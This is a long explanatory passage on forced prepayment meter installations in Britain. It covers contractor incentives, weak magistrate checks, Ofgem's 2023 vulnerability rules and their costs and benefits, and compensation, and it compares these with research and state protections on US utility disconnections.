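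Suppliers told MPs that they could not identify vulnerable customers who refused to engage. An MP replied by citing a Citizens Advice analysis in which 86% of customers moved to prepayment had been in contact with their supplier. Those customers had sought the charity's help, so they were probably more likely than most to have contacted their supplier too. Ofgem's findings nonetheless confirm that customers' silence was only part of the problem. Some suppliers failed to record vulnerabilities that customers had told them about, and some rejected customers' offers to pay by direct debit before going ahead with a warrant.

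Johnston did not accept that a failure to respond might be a sign of vulnerability. But a supplier that took silence as permission to force a meter on someone would be most likely to do so to the care worker in the earlier example when she was least able to manage it.

### How the contractors were paid

*The Times* reported that Arvato's agents earned bonuses for force-fitting meters. The trade magazine Utility Week repeated a passage in which one agent said that anyone who walked away from every tearful single mother "won't be earning any bonus". Arvato denied this, saying that it did not reward one outcome over another, according to Credit Strategy's *Arvato Financial Solutions "acts compliantly at all times"*.

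Debbie Nolan, Arvato's managing director, told MPs that British Gas paid Arvato by the hour for visits, which gave agents time to look for vulnerability. She said the agents received a salary, plus a bonus if the first visit went ahead. That visit took place before the warrant, and fitting a meter later earned them nothing extra. Roy's inquiry also concluded that the scheme was not designed to favour prepayment, but it recommended that if British Gas kept bonuses for warrant officers, the company should be able to take them back from anyone who repeatedly broke the rules.

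The agent's unguarded remark therefore conflicts with the account of two companies that have an interest in denying it. Nolan may have described the scheme as written while local managers ran it differently, or the agent may have misunderstood it or been boasting. Ofgem did not list pay among the most serious breaches in its British Gas decision, so the public evidence does not establish that bonuses caused the wrongful installations there.

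Richburns had a more obvious financial interest in completing warrants. It carried them out for Scottish Power, E.ON and Npower, and Johnston said it was paid only for those it executed, and got nothing if a court refused the application or the supplier withdrew it. He also said the company was paid for "what we do on the door", but it is unclear whether that included walking away. Its agents earned bonuses for getting a payment, a repayment arrangement or information about a new tenant.

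Since 2024, a supplier applying for prepayment warrants has had to swear that no staff have an incentive based on how many meters they install. This addresses the bonuses that *The Times* described, but it does not clearly cover a fee that a supplier pays to a contracting company for each warrant the company completes.

However they pay their contractors, suppliers have their own incentive to overlook vulnerability. Ofgem's price cap limits what they can charge and includes an allowance for running costs, such as bad debt. Roy pointed out that Ofgem based the allowance on a relatively low-cost supplier, which puts pressure on the others to spend less on debt. If a supplier finds a vulnerable household at the door, the debt stays unpaid and the visit is wasted, which is a reason for someone else to check the supplier's work.

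### Why nobody caught it

Magistrates were supposed to provide an outside check. In evidence to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee and the Justice Committee, Robin Cantrill-Fenwick, a magistrate who resigned in 2022 partly over these warrants, described how the job had changed. Before 2019, a warrant officer working for the supplier came to court and answered questions under oath. Magistrates had a separate application for each household and could ask about young children, disability or how often anyone had tried to contact the household.

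From 2019 the officer joined by telephone and the magistrates saw a spreadsheet. Cantrill-Fenwick usually dealt with 50 to 100 cases at a time. The officer swore that the company had complied with its licence, which was meant to cover vulnerability, and the magistrates had no information they could use to question that claim. Cantrill-Fenwick compared the magistrates' role to that of an algorithm that approves any correctly completed application.

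The official figures fit his account. Courts rejected 1,824 energy warrant applications in 2019 and 43 in 2020. Between July 2021 and December 2022 they granted 536,139 and refused 75, about one refusal for every 7,100 warrants. Better applications from suppliers are unlikely to explain such an abrupt fall in refusals in the year after the procedure changed.

The BBC's *Courts waved through warrants to forcefit prepayment meters* reported that a leading magistrate had advised colleagues internally that the older checks were "disproportionate" now that suppliers wanted to fit prepayment meters instead of disconnecting people. Lists ran from 100 to 1,000 cases and hearings took 15 minutes at most, which allowed at most nine seconds per household on the shortest list and less than one second on the longest. The Magistrates' Association (2023) maintained that magistrates had followed the correct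 procedures, which may well be true, since the procedure no longer required them to look at individual households.

The court relied on the supplier's assurance, and the supplier relied partly on what contractors reported from the doorstep. Nolan said that Arvato passed on what its agents had seen and left the decision to British Gas, which held the licence. British Gas had three full-time staff monitoring Arvato, or one for about every 19,400 warrant visits in 2022. They also oversaw the rest of Arvato's debt collection.

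Other checks gave false reassurance. O'Shea said that Centrica's internal auditors had gone out with Arvato only weeks before the *Times* report and found no problems. In September 2022, Ofgem had placed British Gas in its best category, "no material weaknesses", in a review of how suppliers treated vulnerable customers. Ofgem's chief executive, Jonathan Brearley, told the two committees that the review had found some weaknesses in how British Gas managed its contractors, but conceded that Ofgem's picture of the company did not match Arvato's behaviour. His colleague Neil Lawrence said that Ofgem was now putting more emphasis on what happened to customers. A company can do well in a review that concentrates on policies and procedures even if its staff do not follow them, and PwC's sample of individual cases showed how often they had not been followed.

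Under the 2024 court rules, magistrates again examine some individual cases. They hear general evidence for the whole list of applications, then ask detailed questions about a few households, including whether anyone has visited and whether the supplier knows of a vulnerability. The recommended sample is five applications from a list of under 100, and ten from a longer one. If the sample is satisfactory, the court can approve the rest together.

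Small samples often miss problems. If one in ten applications on a long list is unsound, a magistrate who checks ten at random has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding no faults. With a sample of five, the chance is 59%. These figures assume that the magistrate spots every fault in the sample, which can't happen if the supplier never learned of the customer's vulnerability.

Finding a fault does not always stop a magistrate from approving the rest of the list either. End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Secret court hearings continue to punish homes in energy debt* summarises a newspaper investigation that described a magistrate who examined ten applications and found that two broke procedural rules. The supplier's side withdrew those two, two sound ones took their place, and the magistrate approved the remaining warrants without further checks. The Chief Magistrate began reviewing the process,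 but by May 2026 senior judges and the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, were backing the process, according to GB News' *Ed Miliband backs secret court hearings to give energy firms warrants*.

A sample of ten applications is too small for a precise estimate, but two failures among them suggest that about a fifth of the unexamined applications could have had similar faults. Adding two sound applications to the sample did not reduce that number.

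## How did the regulator turn vulnerability into rules?

For years, the main standard for magistrates sampling a supplier's applications was the phrase "safe and reasonably practicable", and suppliers largely decided for themselves which illnesses and ages mattered. Ofgem's *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023), a decision that took effect on 8 November 2023, added named conditions, ages and minimum numbers of contacts.

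The rules were based on the voluntary code of April 2023, which nobody had tried on a real household because suppliers had paused involuntary installations. Ofgem went ahead with binding rules, which most charities wanted urgently, although most suppliers wanted a longer trial first.

Ofgem set out the process in suppliers' licences and the protected categories in separate guidance. Suppliers previously had to "have regard to" such guidance, but they must now comply with it. Ofgem is likely to consider enforcement even for a single breach.

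### The two lists

A supplier may never carry out an involuntary installation in a do-not-install household. It may carry one out in a further-assessment household, but only after examining the case.

| | Do not install | Further assessment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A child under 2, or someone aged 75 or over without support in the house | Other homes with a child aged 5 or under, or someone aged 75 or over |
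| Physical health | Chronic, severe or terminal illness, such as cancer, heart disease or organ failure; a medical need for a warm home | Other serious conditions, such as Parkinson's disease, malnutrition or multiple sclerosis |
| Equipment | Powered medical equipment, including stairlifts and refrigerated medicine; health alarms | |
| Mental health and development | Only if nobody in the home can use the meter | Clinical depression, dementia, schizophrenia, learning disabilities |
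| Temporary situations | | Pregnancy, bereavement |
| Using the meter | Nobody in the home can reach it, work it and top it up | |

Ofgem also encourages suppliers to make sure prepayment is safe in any home with a child under 16 or an adult over 65. It describes the entries on both lists as examples.

A program can easily check some entries, such as whether a child is under two, using a date of birth. Others need a judgement that the supplier is badly placed to make, such as whether someone's illness gives them a medical need for a warm home. The guidance gives sickle cell disease and circulatory disease as examples, but suppliers do not hold medical records.

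Even the rules for named illnesses were inconsistent. According to Citizens Advice's *Statutory Consultation*, the charity's response to the draft, emphysema and chronic bronchitis were on the do-not-install list, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was on the list that allowed an assessment. COPD is mainly a collective name for those two illnesses. A program that followed the draft would have forbidden the meter if a call handler typed "emphysema" but permitted an assessment if the handler typed "COPD" for the same customer. Ofgem called this an oversight and moved COPD to the do-not-install list.

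The two lists still overlap. The do-not-install list covers "chronic/severe" conditions, but the further-assessment list names Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, which are both chronic. A person can work out that the named entry should take priority, but someone has to write that rule down for a program to apply it.

Citizens Advice also wanted dementia and Alzheimer's disease on the do-not-install list. It described a man it called Carl, who had serious dementia. He rang the charity, confused, when his supply was off, and did not know who his supplier was. He was cold, had no hot water and had been awake for 24 hours. His wife usually helped him, but she had gone out. Under the final rules, Carl's home is not automatically on the list, because someone who lives there can work the meter.

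Ofgem declined the change because these conditions vary widely in severity and are hard to define and identify. It added that suppliers would probably expect more evidence of a condition if it ruled out prepayment altogether. This is a serious objection to long lists, since people in a crisis find it hard to get medical letters. But Ofgem accepted the same risk for heart disease and COPD, which also range from mild to disabling.

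Suppliers wanted to assess gas and electricity separately. They argued that someone who relies on an electric ventilator might still manage a prepayment meter for gas. In the earlier notation, *h*(*i*, *a*, *t*), this would treat the two fuels as different actions, *a*, with different harms. Ofgem refused because gas central heating needs electricity to run, and a person who depends on medical equipment often needs a warm home too. It also thought separate assessments would make the process too complicated. The single rule protects some households more than they need, but it gives suppliers fewer chances to make mistakes.

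### When the supplier does not know

A supplier can check several of the conditions around the lists from its own records, including the debt trigger. The draft allowed a supplier to begin the process once a debt had lasted three months *or* reached £200 per fuel. Ofgem changed "or" to "and" because it thought acting on a £200 debt before three months had passed would be premature.

The final text still contains a small contradiction. The licence requires a debt of *more than* the amount in the guidance, but the guidance sets that amount at £200 *or more*. A programmer would have to choose which to follow for a customer who owes exactly £200.

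The requirement for ten contact attempts raised a similar problem. Customers have 28 days to pay after a written demand before a supplier can install a prepayment meter. Some suppliers started counting their 90 days of contact when an account went into debit, and others when it fell into arrears. If the first 28 days did not count, suppliers on the shorter timetable would have had 62 days for all ten attempts. Citizens Advice wanted contacts made in those 28 days left out of the total. Ofgem decided that the period begins with the written demand and lasts three months, so those contacts count. To avoid harassing the customer, a supplier that has only a postal address may make fewer than ten attempts, which means the customers who are hardest to reach may get the fewest. The supplier must still show that it looked for a phone number or email address.

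At the welfare visit, trained staff must record audio or wear a body camera. Suppliers had agreed to keep the recordings for two years, but Ofgem extended this to five so that investigators could check what happened. A welfare officer, or another senior person with authority to decide borderline cases, must attend or be available by phone. Suppliers may not link staff incentives to the number of installations, and they must accept relevant information from organisations such as Citizens Advice. These requirements respond directly to the poor records and weak oversight that auditors found at British Gas.

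Ofgem's precautionary principle requires suppliers to assume that anyone facing an involuntary installation for debt is probably in financial difficulty, and so more likely to self-disconnect. In practice, this assumption matters most for households on the further-assessment list. If a supplier knows or has good reason to believe that a household belongs on that list, it must assess whether the household can afford the energy it needs. If the supplier concludes that the household would lose supply often or for long periods, with a risk of significant harm, it cannot go ahead with the installation.

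The care worker with recurrent depression falls into this category if her supplier knows about her illness, but she would pass an affordability check. Ofgem also tells suppliers to assess how badly self-disconnection could affect a customer because of a listed condition. But her supplier would have to ask her what happens when she is ill to learn that she stops topping up.

A supplier that knows nothing about her has more freedom, because it may use its discretion after an unanswered visit, as it could with the couple who left their letters unopened. When asked for more guidance, Ofgem replied that the supplier would be proceeding at its own risk. The supplier may later have to reverse the installation if it discovers a vulnerability, but the customer bears the consequences until then.

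The rules settle most cases in which a supplier knows that a listed condition applies. When the supplier does not know, the rules leave the decision largely to the supplier, which is also the company owed the money.

### Why 75, and why two?

In the draft, the do-not-install list covered people over 85 with no support at home. Citizens Advice argued for keeping them on it. Its casework suggested that people of this age are more likely to live on fixed incomes, need more energy to feel comfortable and have more trouble contacting their supplier online. In one case, the gas card of an elderly man who lived alone stopped working. His supplier gave him conflicting advice, and debt built up on the meter while he waited for a replacement. When the new card came, he had £5 to put on it, and the meter took the money for the debt.

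Two of the consumer groups that responded wanted the age lowered to 75, and two wanted 65. Another respondent suggested 60. Ofgem received more than 19,000 responses through a campaign by the petition group 38 Degrees, 97% of them in favour of protecting over-85s. Ofgem noted that these respondents had probably not read the proposals in full.

Suppliers opposed to the age category said age should be one consideration among several. A healthy 86-year-old with a good pension and a smartphone might have no difficulty with a smart prepayment meter. Other suppliers agreed with the age of 85 but doubted the category was necessary, because most people over 85 would fail the "safe and reasonably practicable" test for other reasons. If that is true, the age rule changes few decisions when suppliers assess customers properly, but it protects people whom a poor assessment would miss.

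In its reply, Ofgem used age as a proxy for other risks. Older people are more likely to be seriously ill or disabled, to struggle with digital services and to suffer in a cold home. A threshold of 85 left out many people who faced the same risks, so Ofgem lowered it to 75.

That reasoning supports having an age limit, but it would have supported 70 or 80 as well as 75, and Ofgem cites no evidence that the risk rises sharply at 75. Ofgem estimates that the change added 1.66 million households to the 280,000 already covered. The rule applies only where the older person has no support at home, so a supplier also needs to know who else lives there. British Gas sometimes did not know even the name of the person in debt.

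Respondents disagreed about young children more than about any other group. The draft placed households with a child under five on the further-assessment list, but every consumer group and charity that responded wanted them on the do-not-install list. Citizens Advice described Alex, a single mother on benefits who lived with five children in a damp, mouldy house. Her 15-month-old had severe asthma, so she kept the heating on during the day and ran two humidifiers. She struggled to keep the meter in credit, and the family often went without heat or power. Other respondents cited medical evidence linking cold homes with health problems in children under five.

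Almost all suppliers opposed the change. They repeated their objection to age as the sole test, which applies more directly here because the rule has no condition about other support in the home. Some said prepayment would suit certain families and a ban would discourage suppliers from developing better smart prepayment services. One supplier backed the charities and suggested going further, to children under six.

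Ofgem set the age limit at under two. It reasoned that babies need more calories for growth in a cold home, although it accepted that losing supply could harm a child of any age. It described the choice as a trade-off between protection and bad debt. But Ofgem could not separate the costs of the different groups on the further-assessment list with the data it had, so it had no estimate of how much protecting children up to five would add to costs.

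Ofgem also agreed with charities that suppliers might not yet be able to properly assess households in the further-assessment group, and said it had no evidence that suppliers' processes were robust. This was a good reason to give babies absolute protection. It applied equally to children aged two to five, but Ofgem left their protection to those same assessments.

Ofgem worded the further-assessment entry as "five and under" to match a code on the Priority Services Register. That code does not distinguish a one-year-old from a four-year-old, so a supplier's program also needs a date of birth to apply the under-two rule. Alex's household would have had nine more months of protection based on age. Citizens Advice pointed out that the harm to a child is unlikely to end when the child leaves a narrow age band. Alex's baby had asthma, which might have counted as a severe respiratory disease and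 kept the household on the do-not-install list, but only if the supplier had recorded it.

### What would the protection cost?

Ofgem estimated how many households were in each category. The totals at the bottom are simple sums.

| Do not install | Million households | Further assessment needed | Million households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability and health | 4.09 | Children aged five and under | 1.94 |
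| Over 85 and living alone | 0.28 | Health conditions | 0.65 |
| Other over-75s | 1.66 | Pregnancy | 0.32 |
| Children under two | 1.22 | Bereavement | 1.94 |
| **Total** | **7.25** | **Total** | **4.85** |

Together the categories contain 12.1 million entries, equal to 46% of the 26.3 million households in Ofgem's analysis of who would pay. If the estimates are right, the actual share of households must be lower, because a household that includes a pensioner with heart disease can be counted twice. Most of these households are not in debt, so suppliers would not be considering them for involuntary installation.

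To predict the extra bad debt, Ofgem needed to know how people behave when a company cannot force a prepayment meter on them. It had almost no evidence of this from energy, so it used the water industry, which has no comparable meters, as a comparison. Bad debt was about 3% of revenue in water and 1.5% in energy. An earlier study for Thames Water found that a 1% increase in water bills raised bad debt by 1.18%.

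Ofgem forecast £1,072 million of bad debt under the old rules for the year from April 2023. It then assumed that debt among protected households would follow the pattern seen in the water sector, and kept the original forecast for everyone else. This raised the forecast total to £1,160 million, an increase of £88 million, or £4 per household. Ofgem considered this the most likely outcome.

People might also pay less once they knew that a supplier could not force a meter on them. In a more cautious scenario, Ofgem assumed that protected households' debts would turn bad at a 50% higher rate, which raised the extra cost to £354 million, or £16 per household. The worst case also allowed for suppliers having to remove some existing prepayment meters, which brought the extra cost to £731 million. A separate calculation based on surveys and debt records gave a central figure of £519 million and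 a range of £198 million to £921 million.

Suppliers' early returns suggested that the pause on all involuntary installations was adding £25 million to £30 million of bad debt a month, or £300 million to £360 million a year. Rules that protect only some households should cost less than a pause that protects everyone, although the monthly cost could grow as more debts go unpaid. The early returns are only a rough check, but they therefore fit the first two scenarios better than the worst case.

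Customers pay for the extra bad debt in proportion to the energy they use, so some of the people the rules are meant to protect would help pay for them. In the most likely scenario, a typical high-income household in a large house would pay £6.64 a year. A group that Ofgem describes as having low incomes, disabilities and fuel debt would pay £4.64, more than the £3.75 paid by high earners who use little energy.

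### What is an hour without power worth?

On the other side of the calculation, Ofgem used the value of lost load, an estimate in money of what an interruption of supply costs the customer. It can be many times the price of the energy. The calculation had three steps:

1. From smart meter data on the number and length of self-disconnections, Ofgem estimated how many hours of supply an average prepayment customer loses in a year.
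2. It applied this average to customers who were on the Priority Services Register, paid each bill as it arrived and said they could not afford their energy.
3. It multiplied the hours by average energy use and by low, central and high values of lost load.

The second step gave about 224 million hours without gas and 168 million without electricity. Ofgem valued these hours at £386 million on the low estimate, £795 million on the central one and £1,205 million on the high one. Dividing the values by the hours gives between 58p and £4.18 for an hour without electricity, and between £1.28 and £2.25 for an hour without gas.

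These prices vary with assumptions about the interruption, such as its length and season, but Ofgem applied the same range to every household. An hour without electricity therefore counts the same for someone on a ventilator as for someone with a cold. The calculation measures how much supply vulnerable people would lose, but not the extra harm that makes them vulnerable.

Self-disconnections lasting 28 days or more account for nearly four-fifths of the lost hours, but only about 7% to 11% of self-disconnections in each quarter. Some of the meters may have been in empty homes, where nobody was going without heat, and Ofgem does not describe any adjustment for this.

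Suppliers objected that Ofgem had overstated the benefits, and the second step gives them some support. The survey shares imply that, without the new rules, about 1.4% of all customers would have had the same interruptions over a year as an average prepayment customer. But involuntary installations in 2022 affected under 1% of credit meters, even counting homes that the new rules do not protect. Also, only 72 of the survey's 3,457 respondents were on the register and paid each bill as it arrived, so sampling error alone could change the estimated benefits by almost a quarter in either direction.

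Ofgem replied that it had probably understated the benefits overall. It used the register as a proxy for the protected categories, which cover more people, and it did not put a price on distress or most illness. Either side could be right about the total, because some errors overstate the benefits, others understate them, and nobody has measured how large the errors are.

### Do the benefits exceed the costs?

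Ofgem reported that benefits would be more than six times costs in the most likely scenario, but its published figures do not support this. Costs total £102 million, made up of £88 million in extra bad debt and £14 million in administration. A benefit of £386 million would be 3.8 times that total, and the central benefit of £795 million would be 7.8 times. Ofgem's published ratio of 2 to 1 for the cautious scenario does follow from the central benefit.

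Ofgem did not assign probabilities to its benefit estimates or match them to particular costs, so any combination is possible. The table below divides each benefit by each cost, including administration.

| | Most likely cost, £102m | Cautious cost, £371m | Worst-case cost, £758m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit, £386m | 3.8 | 1.04 | 0.5 |
| Central benefit, £795m | 7.8 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| High benefit, £1,205m | 11.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

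The benefits of the rules exceed the costs in eight of the nine combinations, though only narrowly in two. Ofgem claims that the lowest benefits exceed the highest costs. This is true in the cautious scenario, by £15 million, but not in the worst case.

The costs may look larger than they should because Ofgem counted all the extra bad debt as a loss. Most of that debt is a transfer from customers who pay their bills to customers who do not. Counting only the resources used up, which are the administration and the extra energy, would give a much higher ratio of benefits to costs. Ofgem included the transfer because other customers do have to pay it.

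### The winter death calculation

Ofgem made a second case for the rules by calculating how many winter deaths they would need to prevent to cover their costs. It began with 63,000 excess winter deaths a year (those above the number expected from the rest of the year) and assumed that everyone who died was over 75. It attributed 21.5% of these deaths, or 13,545, to cold homes. It then valued each year of life lost at £60,000, a standard government figure, which gave a total of £9.2 billion.

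A few lines later, Ofgem gives the annual cost as £4.7 billion. Elsewhere in the document, it cites 32,058 excess winter deaths in England in 2020–21. Applying the same method to that number gives £4.69 billion, so Ofgem probably updated the number of deaths but not all the text. Some of its break-even percentages fit the old total and some fit the new one.

Even 32,058 may be too high for an ordinary year. The official statistics Ofgem cites give 13,400 excess deaths for the winter of 2021–22. The next table shows what share of cold-home deaths the rules would have to prevent under each figure.

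| Excess winter deaths | Cost of deaths from cold homes | Share to prevent, most likely cost | Share to prevent, cautious cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,000 | £9.2 billion | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| 32,058 | £4.7 billion | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| 13,400 | £2.0 billion | 5.2% | 18.9% |

Ofgem's method values an average death at about £680,000, so in every row the rules would have to prevent about 150 deaths a year to cover the most likely cost and about 545 to cover the cautious estimate. Those targets are much harder to meet if there are fewer winter deaths to begin with.

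The rules can save only people who would otherwise have had an involuntary installation. In Ofgem's survey, 2% of older customers were in debt to their supplier. If these customers die from the cold at the same rate as other older people, they would account for about 270 of the deaths from cold homes, assuming 63,000 winter deaths. The rules would need to prevent more than half of those 270 deaths. Assuming 32,058 winter deaths, these customers would account for about 140 deaths from cold homes, which is fewer than the rules would need to prevent.

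If either smaller figure is right, preventing deaths among older people is unlikely to justify the cost of the rules by itself. The case for the rules would then depend mainly on the value of lost load, which covers the most likely cost even if the rules prevent no deaths. The benefits could be larger, because older people in debt may well face a higher risk than others, and Ofgem left out deaths among younger people and most of the cost of illness.

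### What is a mistake worth?

Ofgem later reviewed suppliers other than British Gas and set compensation for mistakes they had already made. Customers were due £1,000 for a wrongful installation, £500 where a supplier had not considered their vulnerability, £250 for unfair treatment or too little help with debt, and £40 to £60 for lesser failures. Suppliers paid an average of about £850 for each wrongful installation, rather than the full £1,000, partly because they could not trace every customer. The unpaid money goes to a fund for energy projects.

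The figures below could all apply to a single case of a supplier wrongly moving a vulnerable household to prepayment. The figures for lost load and death come from the 2023 impact assessment.

| What is priced | Value |
|---|---|
| Failing to consider a vulnerability | £500, paid once |
| A wrongful installation | £1,000, paid once |
| A week without gas and electricity | £310 to £1,080 |
| The death of a 75-year-old from cold | About £730,000 |

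At the central value of lost load, a week without either fuel costs a household about £700, so £1,000 covers around ten days. At the low value, it covers about three weeks. If £1,000 were payment for a risk of death, it would match a risk of about 1 in 730 for a 75-year-old.

The compensation also depends on luck. Suppose a supplier ignores two customers' illnesses in the same way, and prepayment turns out to be unsafe for only one of them. That customer receives £1,000 and the other receives £500.

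Compensation is not meant to be a complete measure of harm. Ofgem designed the scale to reflect the potential impact on customers, and suppliers also wrote off debts. But a debt collection system needs a monetary value for a missed case to weigh it against the money recovered, and these figures would lead to different decisions. The customers whom British Gas had excluded from the warrant process owed £1,200 on average. If prepayment would recover the whole debt, a system that counted only the £1,000 payment would approve a prepayment meter even if the supplier were certain to have to pay compensation. A system that used the central value of lost load would reject the meter if the household were expected to spend more than 12 days without gas and electricity.

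## Who gets disconnected, and do legal protections reach them?

A price for lost supply helps only if the company also knows which households are likely to lose their supply. British suppliers rarely disconnect anyone outright, so most research on who gets disconnected comes from the United States. Utilities there disconnect customers for non-payment millions of times a year, and each state sets its own rules about which customers they must not disconnect.

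### Where utilities disconnect most

American utilities seldom publish details of the people they disconnect, so researchers used to rely mainly on surveys. *Assessing demographic vulnerability and weather impacts on utility disconnections in California* (2024), by Sanya Carley of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues, instead used data from four of California's largest utilities to compare disconnections in each zip code with weather and demographics. Carley writes in her summary for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, *A Data-Driven Look at Utility Disconnections*, that the data covered 26 million electric customers.

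Zip codes with larger shares of Black and Hispanic households, or of households with young children, had more disconnections and higher disconnection rates. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for income, housing and energy costs. Disconnections rose in colder months in northern and central California and in hotter months in southern California.

Zip-code data cannot show who within an area lost supply. In a hypothetical example, two zip codes have 1,000 households each. The first has 800 Black and 200 white households, and the utility disconnects 100. The second has 200 Black and 800 white households, and the utility disconnects 40. If everyone in a zip code faced the same risk, 88 of the 140 disconnected households would be Black. But all 140 could be white, and the zip-code totals would be the same.

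Household surveys make that second reading very unlikely. *Addressing energy insecurity* draws on a survey in which Black respondents, tenants, people without a college education, families with more children and people who rely on an electronic medical device were more likely to receive a disconnection notice. Research from the Energy Justice Lab, which Carley runs with political scientist David Konisky, covered households with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. It found that Black and Hispanic households, those with young children and those with medical devices were more likely to face disconnection.

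Disconnection notices are much more common than disconnections. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* cites an estimate from a 2015 federal survey that utilities disconnected 3% of American households and sent notices to another 15%.

Carley concludes that "something unique about race and ethnicity" contributes to disconnection. The California study shows a gap that differences between areas in income and housing do not explain. But it cannot identify the cause, because a zip code's average income is a poor guide to whether a particular family has savings or relatives who can lend it money.

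Utilities' own procedures may contribute to the gap. *Protecting Access to Essential Utility Service During Extreme Heat and Climate Change* (Lusson, 2024), a report for the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, describes software that ranks customers by their perceived risk of not paying. The software uses the age of the account, past late payments, past disconnections and sometimes whether the customer rents. A utility can then disconnect high-risk customers sooner and give low-risk customers longer to pay. Lusson thinks the practice is widespread, but the formulas are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap they explain. If a score counts renting or a past disconnection against customers, groups that are already disconnected more often would get less time to pay.

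Hot weather raises the risk of disconnection weeks later. *High temperatures and electricity disconnections for low-income homes in California* (2022) used records from 300,000 individual low-income households between 2012 and 2017 rather than area averages. Each additional day with a high of 95°F (35°C) raised electricity costs by 1.6% in that billing period and raised the relative risk of disconnection by 1.2% between 51 and 75 days later. Ten such days would raise the risk by about 12%. The extra risk from a hot day on 10 July would fall between 30 August and 23 September, when a weather-based protection might no longer apply.

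### The first national count

In *Electric Utility Disconnections*, Carley, Konisky and Nash (2023) counted nearly 3 million disconnections in 2022 and warned that the true number was much higher, because many states did not require utilities to report them. The federal Energy Information Administration then ran a compulsory survey and published its *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026). Utilities cut off residential electricity about 13.4 million times in 2024, according to *Disconnected*, the Clean Energy Transition Institute's guide to the data.

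Disconnection counts don't show how many households were affected. Public Service Company of Oklahoma reported 58 disconnections for every 100 customers, the highest rate among large investor-owned utilities in Energy and Policy Institute's *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information*. That could mean that 58 households in every 100 were cut off once each, or that ten were cut off about six times each. In Resources for the Future's *Energy Poverty and Utility Disconnections in the United States with Sanya Carley*, Carley says that people who lose supply once are likely to lose it repeatedly.

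The federal survey did not collect data on how long each disconnection lasted, and it reports totals for each utility, so it cannot show which customers were disconnected. It does show that disconnection rates differ widely between utilities. The cooperative South Kentucky RECC reported about 86 disconnections per 100 customers. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power reported 954 in the whole year, or 0.07 per 100 customers. In 2023 the department had moved to stop disconnecting low-income customers, older customers and some others, and to stop all disconnections during extreme weather.

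### How states specify protection

Carley, Konisky and Nash searched the statutes and regulations of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. The table gives their counts for mid-2023, with one example of each kind of rule.

| Basis for protection | States | Example | Who the example leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weather | 41 | Oklahoma: no disconnection if the forecast for the next 24 hours is below freezing | Anyone the utility cut off on a milder day |
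| Hot weather | 20 | Georgia: no disconnection if a heat advisory is in force before 8 a.m. | Anyone the utility cut off before the advisory |
| Medical condition | 45 | Colorado: a delay if a certificate shows that losing supply would cause or worsen a medical emergency | Ill people without a certificate |
| Older residents | 14 | Alaska: a delay of at least 15 days if the utility knows an elderly person lives there | Anyone the utility does not know about |
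| Disability | 11 | Montana: protection for impairments that substantially limit a customer's life | People with milder impairments |
| Young people | 4 | Massachusetts: no disconnection with a child under 12 months in the home | A family whose youngest child is one |

State protections poorly match the research on who gets disconnected. Several studies find that households with young children are disconnected more often, yet only four states specifically protect them. Definitions of protected groups also vary widely. Idaho covers everyone under 18, but only from December to February, while Alaska does not specify what age counts as elderly.

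Many state rules apply only to investor-owned utilities. City-owned utilities and cooperatives serve about 28% of American customers, and the Energy and Policy Institute calculates that city-owned utilities disconnect customers at nearly twice the rate of investor-owned ones.

### Dates and temperatures

A date rule bars disconnection between two fixed days. In its simplest form, it requires nothing from the household, and a program can apply it by checking only the date. A temperature rule bars disconnection when the forecast or an official warning passes a threshold, so it can cover a heatwave that arrives before a date rule's summer period begins.

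Lusson prefers disconnection bans based on dates to those based on temperature. Under a temperature rule, a utility can stop disconnections one day and resume them the next, or disconnect customers in one part of its territory while sparing those in another that is slightly hotter. Temperature alone also ignores humidity, which makes it harder for the body to cool itself. Illinois lowered its limit from 95°F to 90°F and added heat advisories, which take humidity into account. In California, investor-owned utilities wanted to keep a statewide limit of 100°F (38°C), but regulators refused, according to TURN's *California Strengthens Protections Against Disconnections During Extreme Heat*.

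Even with a lower threshold, a ban on hot-weather disconnections controls only when a utility may cut off power, and a household can stay without it for days afterwards. With a limit of 95°F, a utility could disconnect a home on a day with a forecast of 94°F, and the home could still have no power when the temperature reached 105°F later that week. To prevent this, the rule would have to make utilities reconnect homes before dangerous weather, or check forecasts beyond the next day before disconnecting them.

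Of the 41 states with cold-weather protection, only 17 base it on dates or temperatures alone, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Tracking the Pernicious Challenge of Utility Disconnections*. In the other 24, the household has to qualify. Indiana protects only people who receive energy assistance or are eligible for it. Regulated utilities in Montana may not disconnect customers between 1 November and 1 April if they cannot pay, or if someone in the home is disabled or at least 62, but the household must document whichever reason it relies on.

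Ohio protects customers from disconnection between 15 November and 15 April unless they have been in arrears for at least 30 days. Most people close to disconnection have probably owed money for longer than that, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

The effect of any of these rules is hard to measure because disconnections can also fall where no ban applies. Texas bars retail electricity companies from disconnecting customers in a county that has a heat advisory or had one on either of the previous two days. The rule does not apply to city-owned utilities, but *What the Data Says About Electricity Shutoffs During Sweltering Texas Summers* (Masum, 2026) found that many of them still disconnected customers at a lower rate in summer. Their average disconnection rate fell by 66% between spring and midsummer. Georgetown's fell by 98%, while Bryan's rose by 14%.

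The same utilities sent 10% more final notices in midsummer than in spring. In August, disconnections equalled 7.7% of the notices sent that month, but by October the figure was back to 31.2%, close to its March level. Some of the people spared in August may have been disconnected in autumn instead, although the data do not link individual notices to disconnections.

### Medical certificates

Of the 45 states with medical protections, 41 require a certificate. The household must know the rule exists, find a clinician willing to sign the form, get it to the utility before the deadline and often renew it. Someone without a regular doctor may not be able to get the signature, even if they are very ill. Sixteen states also require a payment agreement.

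States could remove some of these obstacles. South Carolina delays disconnection for up to 30 days once a customer says they intend to get a certificate, but Carley and colleagues found such delays rare elsewhere. Massachusetts lets the medical professional decide what counts as a serious illness, so the utility does not have to match a diagnosis to a list. The National Consumer Law Center recommends letting a phone call start the protection, with the certificate to follow within about a week, and allowing nurses and local health boards to sign as well as doctors.

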